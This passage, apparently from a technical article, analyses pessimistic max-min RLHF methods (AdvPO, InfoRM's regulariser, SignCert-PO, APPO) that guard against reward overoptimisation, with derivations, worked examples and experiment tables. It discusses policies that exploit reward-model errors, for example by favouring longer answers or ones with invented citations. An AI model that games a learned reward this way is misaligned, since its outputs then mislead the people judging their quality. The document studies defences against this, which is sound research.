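The adversary has to search for the worst reward function again after each policy update. If training the policy takes 1,000 updates, and the adversary takes 100 steps after each update and checks the full constraint at every step, it runs the reward model over the whole dataset 100,000 times. Fitting the learned reward takes only a few passes. Starting each search from the previous solution saves some computation, since a small change in the policy often changes the worst reward function only slightly.

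### The worst reward function depends on the policy

The adversary's choice of reward function also can't be stored as a fixed score for each response. Suppose the two responses in the earlier two-prompt example answer the same prompt instead, with the features still $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$, the estimated weights $(1.5,0)$ and the radius 1.

The worst weights for a policy that always gives the first response are about $(1.05,-0.89)$, which score the first response at −0.74 and the second at 2.84. If the developer trains the policy fully on these scores, the policy switches to the second response. The adversary then changes the sign of the second weight, and the policy switches back.

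| Round | Policy always gives | Worst weights | Score of first response | Score of second response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First response | (1.05, −0.89) | −0.74 | 2.84 |
| 2 | Second response | (1.05, 0.89) | 2.84 | −0.74 |
| 3 | First response | (1.05, −0.89) | −0.74 | 2.84 |

The cycle never ends. Each time, the policy switches to a response worth 2.84 under the current weights, and the adversary's reply reduces that response to −0.74. If the policy gives the first response with probability $q$, its worst-case value is

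$$1.5-\sqrt{1+(4q-2)^2},$$

which is highest at $q=1/2$, where it equals 0.5. The policies in the cycle stay on either side of this optimum without ever reaching it.

The usual KL penalty can stop the cycle, but only if it is very strong. If the reference policy gives each response half the time, the coefficient $\beta$ has to exceed 4, whereas the experiments described earlier used values such as 0.01 or 0.2.

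Training on the weights that are worst for the optimal policy doesn't solve the problem either. Those weights, $(0.5,0)$, give both responses a score of 0.5. Without a KL penalty, a policy trained on these scores could always give the first response, which would make its worst-case value −0.74.

Averaging the policies in the cycle gives the even mix here only because the example is symmetric. If the second response had features $(1,-1)$, the policy would still alternate between the two responses, and the average would still be an even mix, with a worst-case value of 0.38. The best policy would give the first response a third of the time and have a worst-case value of 0.5.

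McMahan and colleagues avoid cycles by keeping all the earlier answers. In each round they solve the small game that contains only the policies and cost functions found so far, then find the best reply to that solution and add it to the game. In the symmetric example, the adversary's first two answers are $(1.05,-0.89)$ and $(1.05,0.89)$. The best policy against both is the even mix, which scores at least 1.05 under either one. The adversary then replies with $(0.5,0)$, which lowers the even mix's score to 0.5. No policy can score more than 0.5 under these weights, so the even mix is optimal and the search can stop. This method takes a lot of storage for language models, because each answer kept may be a network with billions of parameters.

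Cycles can also occur when both players take small steps. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) finds that players who continuously follow their own gradients circle the equilibrium in simple two-choice games. Their average over time often reaches the equilibrium. According to *Last iterate convergence in no-regret learning* (2020), most guarantees for such methods apply only to this average, and the final step commonly cycles or diverges. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore state their algorithm as returning the average of all the policies from training.

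### Danskin's theorem

The policy can avoid the cycle if it takes small steps and the adversary finds the exact worst reward function before each one. Danskin's theorem, which dates from 1967, gives the direction of these steps. If $r_\pi$ is the only reward function in the set that is worst for the current policy, then

$$\nabla\underline D(\pi)=\nabla D(\pi;r)\big|_{r=r_\pi}.$$

The gradient of the worst-case value is the gradient of the policy's advantage with the reward function held fixed at $r_\pi$, the worst one for that policy. Changing the policy also changes which reward function is worst, but for a very small change the effect on the value is negligible, because $r_\pi$ already minimises the advantage.

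The two-response example confirms this. At $q=1$, the slope of the worst-case value is

$$-\frac{4(4q-2)}{\sqrt{1+(4q-2)^2}}=-3.58,$$

which is the score of the first response minus the score of the second in round 1 of the table. Instead of switching completely, the policy can now change $q$ by 0.05 times the slope and ask the adversary for new weights. Starting from 1, $q$ goes to 0.82, 0.66, 0.55, 0.51 and then 0.50.

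Developers can therefore keep their usual reinforcement learning code and replace the learned reward with the current worst reward function. The baseline doesn't appear in the gradient because its value doesn't depend on the policy. It still affects training, since it helps determine which reward function is worst.

If several reward functions tie for worst, the worst-case value has a corner and no single gradient. In the earlier example with actions A and B, the worst-case value $\min\{x,1-x\}$ rises with a slope of 1 until $x=1/2$ and then falls with a slope of −1. Steps of a fixed size keep jumping across the corner, so they have to shrink during training.

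The theorem holds even if the reward set is not convex, but it requires the true minimum. If the adversary stops at a reward function that is not the worst, the gradient from that function may point the policy in the wrong direction.

### Too many responses to enumerate

The linear program needs a variable for every response to every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 fragments each. In robotics, visit frequencies often avoid this problem because many paths pass through the same states. They don't help when annotators judge whole responses and the reward is not a sum over steps, because each response then needs its own variable. There are also too many prompts to list, which is the reason *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) gives for replacing the expected objective with an average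 over a finite sample.

Ordinary RLHF also relies on samples, but in the max-min problem the adversary can exploit chance imbalances in them. Suppose the policy in the example gives an even mix, whose worst-case value is 0.5, and the adversary picks the worst weights for a sample of its responses. The estimated worst-case value averages 0.48 with a sample of 100 but only 0.14 with a sample of four, because a sample that small often contains more of one response than the other.

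With a sample of one, the estimate is −0.74, the average of the per-response minima from the previous section. The sample size therefore determines how close the method comes to the max-min objective. Miao and colleagues in effect use a sample of one.

The sample needs to be larger when responses differ in more ways. In the earlier example with 100 prompts that depend on different features, the adversary's penalty is still about 40 per cent too large with a sample of 100 responses. These errors make the method too cautious on average, so they do less harm than failing to find the worst reward function.

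### What theorists have proved

Papers on max-min RLHF say that the problem is hard more often than they prove it. Zhan and colleagues describe the max-min step as "computationally hard in general" and suggest turning the constraint into a penalty. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) says that this approach and approaches based on uncertainty penalties both contain intractable components. Kang and Oh make a similar claim about reward classes as general as neural networks. They add that the version with unknown dynamics has three nested problems, because the adversary must also search for the worst dynamics.

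None of these papers proves that the problem is hard for reward sets, and their claims of hardness rest on the general difficulty of non-convex optimisation. Those claims are too strong for linear rewards whose parameters lie in an ellipsoid, because the worst-case value and the per-response penalty then both have simple formulas.

The closest formal result is Grand-Clément's proof that, when rewards and dynamics are both uncertain, even finding the worst-case value of a fixed policy is NP-hard. A variation on his argument extends the result to known dynamics if the reward can depend nonlinearly on its parameters. The variation relies on the NP-hardness of deciding whether a group of $n$ people contains $k$ who all know one another.

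Give each person $i$ a parameter $x_i\ge0$, with all the parameters adding up to 1. Suppose annotators have never judged a certain new response, and its advantage over the baseline is

$$1-\frac{1}{k-\tfrac12}-\sum_{i,j\text{ acquainted}}x_ix_j,$$

where the sum counts each pair of people twice. A theorem of Motzkin and Straus says that the largest possible value of the sum is $1-1/m$, where $m$ is the size of the largest group who all know one another. The worst-case advantage of the new response is therefore $1/m-1/(k-\tfrac12)$, which is positive if $m$ is less than $k$ and negative otherwise. The max-min policy always gives the new response in the first case and never in the second, so anyone who could compute the policy could also solve the problem about acquaintances. Nobody would design a reward model like this one, so the argument shows that some reward classes are hard but not that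 the ones developers use are among them.

Other results concern min-max problems in general. *Efficient Methods for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization* (2020) notes that without strong assumptions these are at least as hard as general non-convex optimisation, so researchers usually look for local solutions, where neither player can do better by making a small change. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020) proves that finding even approximate local solutions is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. The proof needs constraints that link the two players' choices. In RLHF, the policy doesn't affect which reward functions are in the set, so the result doesn't apply directly. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proves that the problem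 is just as hard when each player's options don't depend on the other's choice.

These proofs concern the worst case over all smooth objectives, and they apply only when both players' problems are non-convex. Bernasconi and Castiglioni point out that many algorithms converge in polynomial time when only one player's problem is non-convex, though possibly only to a local solution. In RLHF the policy is a neural network, so the policy's problem remains non-convex. The adversary's problem becomes convex if the adversary can change only the final layer of the reward model, because the reward is linear in those weights.

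## Restricting the adversary to the reward model's last layer

The last layer of a reward model multiplies the feature vector $\phi(x,y)$ by a list of weights $\theta$. If the adversary may change only these weights, and only within an ellipsoid, an exact formula gives the worst reward function without a search. Adversarial Policy Optimization (AdvPO), a method from Zhang and colleagues, whose uncertainty matrix appeared earlier, applies this formula to language models. The final version of their paper is Zhang, Ton and colleagues, *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024).

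### Solving for the worst weights

AdvPO starts from a reward model trained in the usual way and freezes its features. The adversary may choose any weights that satisfy

$$\|\theta-\hat\theta\|_M\le b,$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the list of learned weights, $b$ is the radius and $M$ is the matrix that adds up the features of individual responses. The derivation works equally well with the matrix of feature differences in place of $M$.

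Let $u$ be the policy's average feature vector minus that of the baseline responses. The usual KL penalty doesn't depend on the weights, so the adversary only has to minimise $\theta^\top u$. With a Lagrange multiplier $\alpha$ for the constraint, the function to minimise is

$$\theta^\top u+\frac{\alpha}{2}\Big(\|\theta-\hat\theta\|_M^2-b^2\Big).$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $\theta$ to zero gives $u+\alpha M(\theta-\hat\theta)=0$, so $\theta=\hat\theta-\frac1\alpha M^{-1}u$. A linear function reaches its minimum on the surface of the ellipsoid, and the weights lie on the surface when $\alpha=\|u\|_{M^{-1}}/b$. The worst weights and the worst-case value are therefore

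$$\theta_\pi=\hat\theta-b\,\frac{M^{-1}u}{\|u\|_{M^{-1}}},\qquad \theta_\pi^\top u=\hat\theta^\top u-b\,\|u\|_{M^{-1}}.$$

The second formula has the same form as the earlier formula for the lowest value over an ellipsoid. Its penalty depends on the responses only through their average, so it applies to the policy as a whole.

This solution is exact for the ellipsoid, but it isn't a lower bound on the worst-case value when the adversary can change the whole network. Restricting the adversary can only raise the minimum, so if the set of reward functions available to the whole-network adversary contains the ellipsoid, AdvPO overestimates the worst-case value over that set.

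Before training the policy, the developer runs the reward model once over the comparisons, computes $M$ and stores its inverse. At each training step, the policy generates a batch of responses. The developer averages their features, subtracts the baseline's average, computes $\theta_\pi$ and scores the batch with these weights instead of the learned ones. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the policy. By Danskin's theorem, treating $\theta_\pi$ as fixed gives the correct gradient. Fixing only $\alpha$ and differentiating the penalty $\frac1\alpha u^\top M^{-1}u$ through both copies of $u$ would double the penalty's gradient.

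### How the reward of one response changes

Under the worst weights, a single response receives the reward

$$\hat r(x,y)-b\,\frac{\phi(x,y)^\top M^{-1}u}{\|u\|_{M^{-1}}}.$$

This correction can raise or lower a response's reward, whereas a per-sample penalty can only lower it. The correction lowers the reward if the response's features point in the direction the policy has moved from the baseline, and raises it if they point the other way.

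Suppose a prompt has two equally accurate answers of different lengths. Relative to the baseline, the long answer has features $(0.5, 2)$ for accuracy and length, and the short one has $(0.5, -1)$. The learned weights are 1 and 0.5, so the learned reward is 1.50 for the long answer and 0 for the short one. Let $M$ be the identity matrix and $b=1$.

| How often the policy gives the long answer | Worst weights | Adjusted reward, long answer | Adjusted reward, short answer |
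|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | (0.22, 1.12) | 2.36 | −1.02 |
| 43% | (0.13, 0.00) | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 80% | (0.66, −0.44) | −0.55 | 0.77 |

In the first row the policy's answers are shorter than the baseline on average, so the worst case is that people value length more than the reward model estimates. The long answer's adjusted reward is then higher than its learned reward. In the last row the policy's answers are longer than the baseline, and the worst case is that people dislike length. At 43 per cent the two answers have equal adjusted rewards, so training stops changing the policy. Without a KL penalty, the policy at this point is the max-min policy, whereas a policy that maximised the learned reward would always give the long answer.

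Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that a single worst reward function penalises all responses in the same direction, and therefore penalises a response with a reliable reward as much as one with an unreliable reward. The direction is shared, but in the table, the size and sign of the correction depend on each response's features. Their objection does hold for uncertainty that cancels in the policy's average, such as the uncertainty about formality in the earlier example with a legal answer and a chat answer.

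Ono and colleagues also point out a problem with algorithms that score each response relative to the average of several responses to the same prompt. These relative scores add up to zero under any weights, so an adversary who tried to minimise their sum would have no effect. AdvPO avoids this if the developer finds the worst weights by comparing the policy with separate baseline responses before computing the relative scores.

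### Estimating the average from a batch

The formula needs the policy's true average features, but training provides only a batch. Let $u_i$ be the feature difference for the $i$-th response in a batch of $n$, and $\bar u$ the average of these differences. Then

$$\mathbb E\big[\|\bar u\|^2_{M^{-1}}\big]=\|u\|^2_{M^{-1}}+\frac Vn,$$

where $V$ is the average squared distance of a single $u_i$ from $u$. The norm is also too large on average, because it is a convex function, which explains the excess caution with small samples in the previous section. With a batch of one, the penalty becomes the per-sample penalty $b\,\|u_1\|_{M^{-1}}$.

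The error can be large because multiplying by $M^{-1}$ puts variation in every direction on a similar scale. Suppose the policy's feature differences vary about as much as the training features in each of 4,096 directions, and their average has moved by one standard deviation in one direction. If the added term $\lambda I$ in $M$ is negligible, $V$ is about 4,096 times $\|u\|^2_{M^{-1}}$. With 64 responses, the batch size Zhang and colleagues used for training, the penalty is about $\sqrt{1+4096/64}=8.1$ times too large. If the average has moved by eight standard deviations, the penalty is 41 per cent too large. A larger $\lambda$ would reduce the error because directions with little variation in the data would count for less.

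The overestimate also affects the corrections to individual responses. Relative to the baseline, the amount subtracted from response $i$ is

$$\frac{b}{n\,\|\bar u\|_{M^{-1}}}\Big(\|u_i\|^2_{M^{-1}}+\sum_{j\ne i}u_i^\top M^{-1}u_j\Big).$$

The first term inside the brackets penalises the response for its own uncertainty, as a per-sample method would. In the example where the policy has moved by one standard deviation, this term accounts for nearly all of the average penalty. The sum over the other responses contains the evidence about how the policy has moved, but it is divided by a norm that is 8.1 times too large, so that part of the correction is 8.1 times too small. A small batch can therefore exaggerate the total penalty while weakening the correction that distinguishes AdvPO from per-sample methods. Increasing the radius strengthens this correction but also amplifies the noise.

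One remedy is to average features over many recent batches, which only requires storing one vector. In the example, bringing the error below 10 per cent would take about 19,500 responses, or 305 batches of 64. The policy changes over that many updates, so the average would lag behind it. Another is to split a batch in two and compute $\bar u_1^\top M^{-1}\bar u_2$ from the averages of the halves. If the halves are independent, this gives an unbiased estimate of the squared norm, but the direction of the correction remains noisy.

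The noise matters most when the baseline is the reference policy, because the true difference $u$ is then zero at the start of training and the batch average points in a random direction. The formula still moves the weights by the full radius in that direction.

### What the last layer leaves out

Zhang and colleagues justify restricting the adversary by arguing that the two parts of the reward model were trained on very different amounts of data. The features draw on the language model's training on a huge body of text, but the last layer's weights are learned only from the comparisons. They cite earlier studies in which retraining only the last layer on a small, cleaner dataset made a network rely much less on misleading cues.

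Their formal result assumes an infinitely wide network. In this limit, training barely changes the features, and the network behaves almost like a linear model. They conclude that, with a stated probability,

$$|r^*(x,y)-\hat r(x,y)|\le b\,\|\phi(x,y)\|_{M^{-1}}+c.$$

Besides the problem with $M$ described earlier, the constant $c$ weakens the guarantee. It covers the part of the true reward that the last layer can't represent, and nothing in the bound implies that it shrinks as comparisons accumulate. Zhang and colleagues drop $c$ because it is the same for every response, but $c$ only bounds the error, which can differ between responses. If the error raises the policy's estimated reward and lowers the baseline's, AdvPO's worst-case value can exceed the true advantage by up to $2c$.

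Freezing the features also hides some errors completely. If the reward model gives the same features to a legal answer with real citations and one with invented citations, no choice of last-layer weights can separate the two, so their rewards appear certain to be equal. An adversary that could change earlier layers might separate them.

Ono and colleagues make this limitation more precise by measuring how far the reward model's parameters must move before a response's score crosses the average for its prompt. To first order, this distance is never shorter when only the last layer can move, so a last-layer adversary tends to make reward models look more robust than they are. The last-layer distance is still informative for ranking responses by robustness. With a 1-billion-parameter model and 500 prompts, it had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often a response stayed on the same side of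 the average after random changes to all the parameters.

Zhang and colleagues tested the last-layer uncertainty by using a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on its labels, with 30 per cent of them flipped at random, and recorded the uncertainty as the policy overoptimised. The two datasets were Anthropic HH, which has about 170,000 comparisons of assistant dialogues, and TL;DR, which has comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts.

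| Measure of uncertainty | Correlation with reward error, HH | Correlation with reward error, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer of one 7B model | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Variance of three 7B models | 0.980 | 0.909 |
| Variance of three 3B models | 0.787 | −0.594 |

Uncertainty computed from the last layer of one model tracked the growing error at least as well as uncertainty computed from three models of the same size. But uncertainty and error both rise during training, so they correlate strongly even if the uncertainty is poor at identifying which responses in a batch are overrated. The test is stronger evidence for using last-layer uncertainty as a warning sign than for using it to adjust individual rewards.

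The choice of language model may matter more than the uncertainty method. *RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compares uncertainty methods for reward models, including ensembles and single models with an uncertain last layer. It finds that model size and initialisation have the largest effects, and suggests that most earlier work could have done better by starting from models already tuned to predict rewards.

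### A tuned radius has no confidence level

Zhang and colleagues tune the ellipsoid's squared radius, trying values up to 15, because, they say, it is hard to decide in advance how likely the ellipsoid should be to contain the true weights. They look for a value that stops the policy's uncertainty from rising late in training and gives the highest reward on validation prompts.

The Laplace approximation, which Ono and colleagues describe for the last layer, shows how small these values are. It treats the true weights as normally distributed around the learned ones, and its matrix uses feature differences and gives more weight to evenly matched comparisons. The 95 per cent lower bound on the advantage of a single policy chosen in advance is 1.64 standard deviations below the estimate. An ellipsoid that contains all 4,096 weights with 95 per cent probability needs a squared radius of about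 4,250. Measured with $M$, the squared radius would need to be at least that large, because $M$ counts every direction at least as heavily as the approximation's matrix does. Under this approximation, an ellipsoid with a squared radius of 15 almost certainly excludes the true weights.

A small radius can still work, because the policy's guarantee only requires the worst-case value to be low enough for the policies that training might choose, and these may depend on far fewer than 4,096 directions. But the developer can't tell from the tuned radius how likely that is.

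Better training labels might make the uncertainty estimates more reliable. Hahami and colleagues point out that ordinary comparison data record a 51 per cent preference and a 99 per cent preference as the same win. They recommend recording how confident annotators are and training with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities.

### The original experiments

Zhang and colleagues first tested AdvPO with the 13-billion-parameter model as the true reward. They removed the KL penalty to encourage overoptimisation and trained for 1,500 steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Under ordinary PPO, the true reward eventually fell on both datasets while the learned reward kept rising. AdvPO kept the true reward high and the policy much closer to its starting point.

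They then used human comparisons to train 7-billion-parameter LLaMA reward models and policies, with a KL coefficient of 0.05. For the final test they sampled 200 prompts from HH and 100 from TL;DR. GPT-4 compared each pair of responses twice, with their positions swapped. If its two verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie, three people judged the pair and the majority decided.

| Opponent of AdvPO | HH: AdvPO won / lost | TL;DR: AdvPO won / lost |
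|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31.0% / 20.0% | 75% / 18% |
| PPO with baseline responses | 35.5% / 25.0% | 55% / 39% |
| Last-layer uncertainty as a per-sample penalty | 36.0% / 24.5% | 67% / 30% |
| AdvPO without baseline responses | 36.5% / 30.5% | 74% / 17% |
| Variance penalty, three 7B reward models | 29.3% / 21.9% | 60% / 33% |
| Variance penalty, three 3B reward models, with baseline responses | 38.0% / 21.5% | 76% / 19% |

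AdvPO won more often than it lost against every opponent. Lemma 4.2 implies that AdvPO is less conservative than the per-sample penalty at the same radius, but the comparison between them probably doesn't isolate that difference, because the per-sample version also appears to have had no baseline responses.

The baseline responses seem to account for much of AdvPO's gain on TL;DR. AdvPO beat ordinary PPO by 57 points and beat its own version without baseline responses by the same margin, so in these comparisons with full AdvPO, taking the worst case over the whole policy gave no visible benefit without baseline responses. The per-sample penalty did better, losing to AdvPO by 37 points. On HH, the version without baseline responses did better than the per-sample penalty, losing to AdvPO by 6 points compared with 11.5.

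AdvPO and PPO with baseline responses both use those responses, so the margin between them is the best estimate of what pessimism adds. On TL;DR, AdvPO led by 16 points, with 55 wins and 39 losses. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 12 per cent of the time. For AdvPO's comparison with the per-sample penalty on HH, the figure is about 5 per cent. Both figures account for chance in which prompts were sampled, but not for differences between training runs.

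Baseline responses helped even ordinary PPO, which is surprising because subtracting their reward doesn't change which policy is best under a fixed reward function. The subtraction can make training less noisy, because some prompts have higher rewards than others whatever the policy writes. In AdvPO it also affects the adversary's choice, as explained earlier. The experiments don't separate these two effects. Baseline responses alone weren't enough to match AdvPO. The ensemble of 3-billion-parameter models had them and still lost by 57 points on TL;DR, where its uncertainty estimates were also the least accurate.

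Two training details make the results harder to interpret. For ordinary PPO, Zhang and colleagues kept the policy version with the highest reward on validation prompts. For AdvPO, they also required that uncertainty had not kept rising. Applying the same rule to PPO might have selected an earlier, less overoptimised policy. They also rescaled AdvPO's rewards after subtracting the uncertainty penalty, so that the penalty wouldn't act like a lower learning rate. Rescaling changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty, so the algorithm they ran doesn't exactly maximise the objective in the derivation.

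### InfoRM's regulariser

Miao and colleagues derive a different penalty from a similar ellipsoid. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each prompt and response into a shorter feature vector $z(x,y)$, typically with 64 to 256 numbers. Training encourages this vector to keep what predicts people's preferences and discard the rest. During reinforcement learning, each response pays the penalty

$$\gamma\sqrt{(z(x,y)-m)^\top S^{-1}(z(x,y)-m)},$$

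where $m$ and $S$ are the mean and covariance of the feature vectors of responses from the starting policy. The square root is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a response is relative to the normal variation in each direction. Miao and colleagues introduced the penalty after seeing that overoptimised responses appeared as outliers in this feature space.

In their appendix, they connect the penalty to the max-min objective by giving each response its own worst case, as described earlier, which produces a lower bound. They also assume that the two responses in each comparison are independent and that the features average zero, so the covariance of the feature differences equals $2S$. Finally, they insert the mean $m$ into the penalty and replace the theoretical radius with a tuned coefficient, recommending $\gamma=0.1$. After these last two changes, even the lower bound no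 longer follows from the derivation.

The independence assumption is doubtful because both responses answer the same prompt. If the prompt determines 99 per cent of the variance of a feature, such as whether the text is about medicine, the covariance of the differences in that direction is $0.02S$ instead of $2S$. The comparisons then determine that feature's weight ten times less precisely than the formula implies.

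InfoRM's regulariser never raises a reward, because it penalises movement away from the mean in every direction. If its features record length, it would penalise any answer of unusual length, even a short one given after the policy had become too wordy, which AdvPO could reward. But it needs no average over the current policy, so it avoids the batch problem.

In tests on Llama 2 7B, with GPT-4 as the judge, adding the regulariser to InfoRM made little difference on helpfulness prompts, winning 28.2 per cent of comparisons and losing 24.2 per cent. It helped more on harmlessness prompts, winning 39.2 per cent and losing 16.3 per cent. An ordinary KL penalty did much worse than the regulariser on helpfulness prompts, winning 13.0 per cent of comparisons and losing 57.0 per cent. The gap was smaller on harmlessness prompts, where the KL penalty won 24.2 per cent and lost 30.0 per cent.

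### Later tests

Ono and colleagues found no public code for AdvPO, so they wrote their own version and compared it with a new method, SignCert-PO. Both methods let the adversary change only the last layer, but SignCert-PO considers each response separately. For each prompt the policy writes eight responses, and $a_i$ is the learned reward of the $i$-th minus the average of the group. SignCert-PO replaces $a_i$ with

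$$a_i\left(1-\frac{\epsilon\,\|\phi_i-\bar\phi\|_2}{|a_i|}\right),$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average feature vector of the group and $\epsilon$ is the radius. This moves each relative reward towards zero by an amount that grows with how unusual the response is within its group. If the amount is larger than $|a_i|$, the sign changes, and training pushes the policy in the opposite direction.

A larger reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano judged each method's responses against reference answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won. Ordinary training means Dr. GRPO, which uses the same relative rewards without correcting for uncertainty.

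| Policy and task | Before RL | Ordinary training | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, TL;DR | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, TL;DR | 27.3 | 66.9 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B, TL;DR | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, TL;DR | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, AlpacaFarm | 37.8 | 26.9 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, AlpacaFarm | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

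AdvPO helped most with the smallest model, where ordinary training gained very little. It matched ordinary training for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on TL;DR and did worse for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, ordinary training made both policies worse. AdvPO avoided most of this damage but left the policies about as good as they were before training.

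SignCert-PO scored higher than AdvPO in all six settings, though some of the gaps are small relative to the variation between runs. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that their adversary is more conservative than one shared across responses, so less pessimism doesn't by itself make a method better. SignCert-PO also differs from AdvPO in comparing responses to the same prompt, which removes the features they share, and in adapting the radius to each batch so that a chosen fraction of the relative rewards change sign. Researchers testing their own method may also implement it better than its rivals. Ono and colleagues did tune every method, including AdvPO's radius, but they used the judge's scores, which a developer with only the learned reward would not have.

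In these tests, a training step took about 45 to 53 per cent longer with AdvPO than with ordinary training. Finding the worst weights takes little computation, so much of the extra time probably went on processing the baseline responses. AdvPO also needs the comparisons the reward model was trained on to compute $M$, and developers who use someone else's reward model often don't have them.

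## Replacing the constraint with a penalty and training the reward model against the policy

AdvPO makes the worst reward function easy to find by letting the adversary change only the last layer. Another relaxation lets the adversary change the whole network but drops the rule that the reward function must fit the data well. The adversary may choose any function in the class but is penalised for fitting the comparisons badly.

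Zhan and colleagues suggest this in an appendix as a practical version of their algorithm. The problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{r\in\mathcal G}\ \big[J(\pi;r)-J(\mu;r)-w\,\ell(r)\big],$$

where $-\ell(r)$ is the negative log-likelihood of the comparisons. The weight $w$ replaces the slack $\zeta$ of the likelihood set. A large weight keeps the adversary close to the learned reward, and a small one allows functions that fit the data poorly.

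### When the penalty and the constraint agree

Suppose $r_w$ is the adversary's best choice against a particular policy. Any function that fits the data at least as well as $r_w$ must give the policy at least as large an advantage, because otherwise the adversary would have chosen it. So $r_w$ is also the worst function in the likelihood set with slack $\ell(\hat r)-\ell(r_w)$.

The converse requires convexity. When rewards are linear in their weights, then for each policy, every positive slack has a matching $w$. With neural networks, some slacks may have no matching $w$.

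The penalty weight that matches a given slack depends on the policy. In the earlier example, annotators preferred one response to another in 73 of 100 comparisons. If the policy always gives the preferred response and the baseline always gives the other, a slack of 3 lets the adversary lower the reward gap between them from 0.99 to 0.46, and a weight of 0.086 has the same effect. If the policy gives the preferred response only half the time, the adversary gains half as much from lowering the gap by a given amount but incurs the same penalty. With the same weight, it lowers the gap only to 0.72, which corresponds to a slack of 0.8.

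For linear rewards, we can compare the two penalties directly. If the adversary pays $\frac w2\|\theta-\hat\theta\|_A^2$ for moving the weights, the lowest total is

$$\hat\theta^\top u-\frac{1}{2w}\|u\|_{A^{-1}}^2,$$

whereas an ellipsoid of radius $f$ gives $\hat\theta^\top u-f\|u\|_{A^{-1}}$. Moving twice as far from the baseline in the same direction quadruples the first penalty and doubles the second. AdvPO avoids this difference by recalculating its multiplier for every policy.

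Even when the two problems have different solutions, the penalised one gives a lower bound. For any weight $w\ge0$,

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal G}\Big\{D(\pi;r)+w\big[\ell(\hat r)-\zeta-\ell(r)\big]\Big\}\ \le\ \underline D(\pi),$$

because the bracket is zero or negative for every function in the likelihood set. The terms $\ell(\hat r)$ and $\zeta$ are the same for every policy, so maximising the penalised objective maximises a lower bound on the worst-case value. This is true for neural networks too, provided the adversary finds the true minimum. The penalty applies to the policy as a whole, since one reward function scores all its responses.

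A badly chosen weight makes the bound loose. A reward function with a typical error of $e$ on the compared pairs can underrate a policy with coverage coefficient $C$ by up to $Ce$, but the error lowers the reward function's log-likelihood by roughly a constant times $Ne^2$. The adversary's best choice of $e$ then loosens the bound by about $C^2/(wN)$, and the slack loosens it by another $w\zeta$. These two terms balance when $w$ is proportional to $C/\sqrt{N\zeta}$. The weight on the total log-likelihood should therefore fall roughly as $1/\sqrt N$, so a weight on the average should rise as $\sqrt N$.

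Kang and Oh warn that using the average log-likelihood with no multiplier gives no statistical guarantee. A constant weight on the average makes $w$ proportional to $1/N$, so the term $C^2/(wN)$ in the calculation above stays the same however many comparisons there are.

### Alternating steps and instability

Zhan and colleagues propose solving the penalised problem with alternating gradient steps. The policy step makes the policy's own responses more likely in proportion to their current reward. The reward step then lowers the reward of a response sampled from the policy, raises the reward of a baseline response, and improves the reward model's fit to a randomly chosen comparison.

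The penalty removes one of the obstacles described earlier. Checking whether a function is in the likelihood set requires scoring the whole dataset, but a single random comparison gives an unbiased estimate of the penalty's gradient if its contribution is multiplied by $N$.

It doesn't make training stable, because the policy and the reward can still cycle as described earlier. Zhan and colleagues point to successful adversarial training in ordinary offline reinforcement learning but report no experiments of their own.

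### APPO: a game without a confidence set

Adversarial Preference-based Policy Optimization (APPO), from Kang and Oh, is designed for control tasks in which annotators compare trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions. It first fits a reward function $\hat r$ to the comparisons. The adversary then pays for changing the reward gaps between pairs of trajectories:

$$E(r)=\mathbb E_{\tau,\tau'\sim\mu}\Big|\big[r(\tau)-r(\tau')\big]-\big[\hat r(\tau)-\hat r(\tau')\big]\Big|.$$

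Here $\mu$ is both the policy that collected the data and the baseline. Computing $E$ requires no preference labels, so APPO can also use unlabelled trajectories.

The adversary chooses $r$ to minimise $D(\pi;r)+w\,E(r)$. Let $L(\pi)$ be the minimum, and let $C$ be the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under the best policy $\pi^*$ and its probability under $\mu$. Replacing $\hat r$ with $r$ lowers the advantage of $\pi^*$ by at most $C\,E(r)$ and adds a penalty of $w\,E(r)$. If $w$ is at least $C$, the penalty is at least as large as the reduction, so $L(\pi^*)=D(\pi^*;\hat r)$. This guarantee does not extend to policies that stray further from the data.

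The guarantee follows in a few steps if both players solve their problems exactly. Let $\varepsilon=E(r^*)$ be the typical error of the learned gaps. The adversary could have chosen $r^*$, so the final policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$D(\hat\pi;r^*)\ge L(\hat\pi)-w\varepsilon\ge L(\pi^*)-w\varepsilon= D(\pi^*;\hat r)-w\varepsilon\ge D(\pi^*;r^*)-(w+C)\varepsilon.$$

The loss is at most $(w+C)\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The lower bound on the true advantage is therefore $L(\pi) - w\varepsilon$, not $L(\pi)$ itself.

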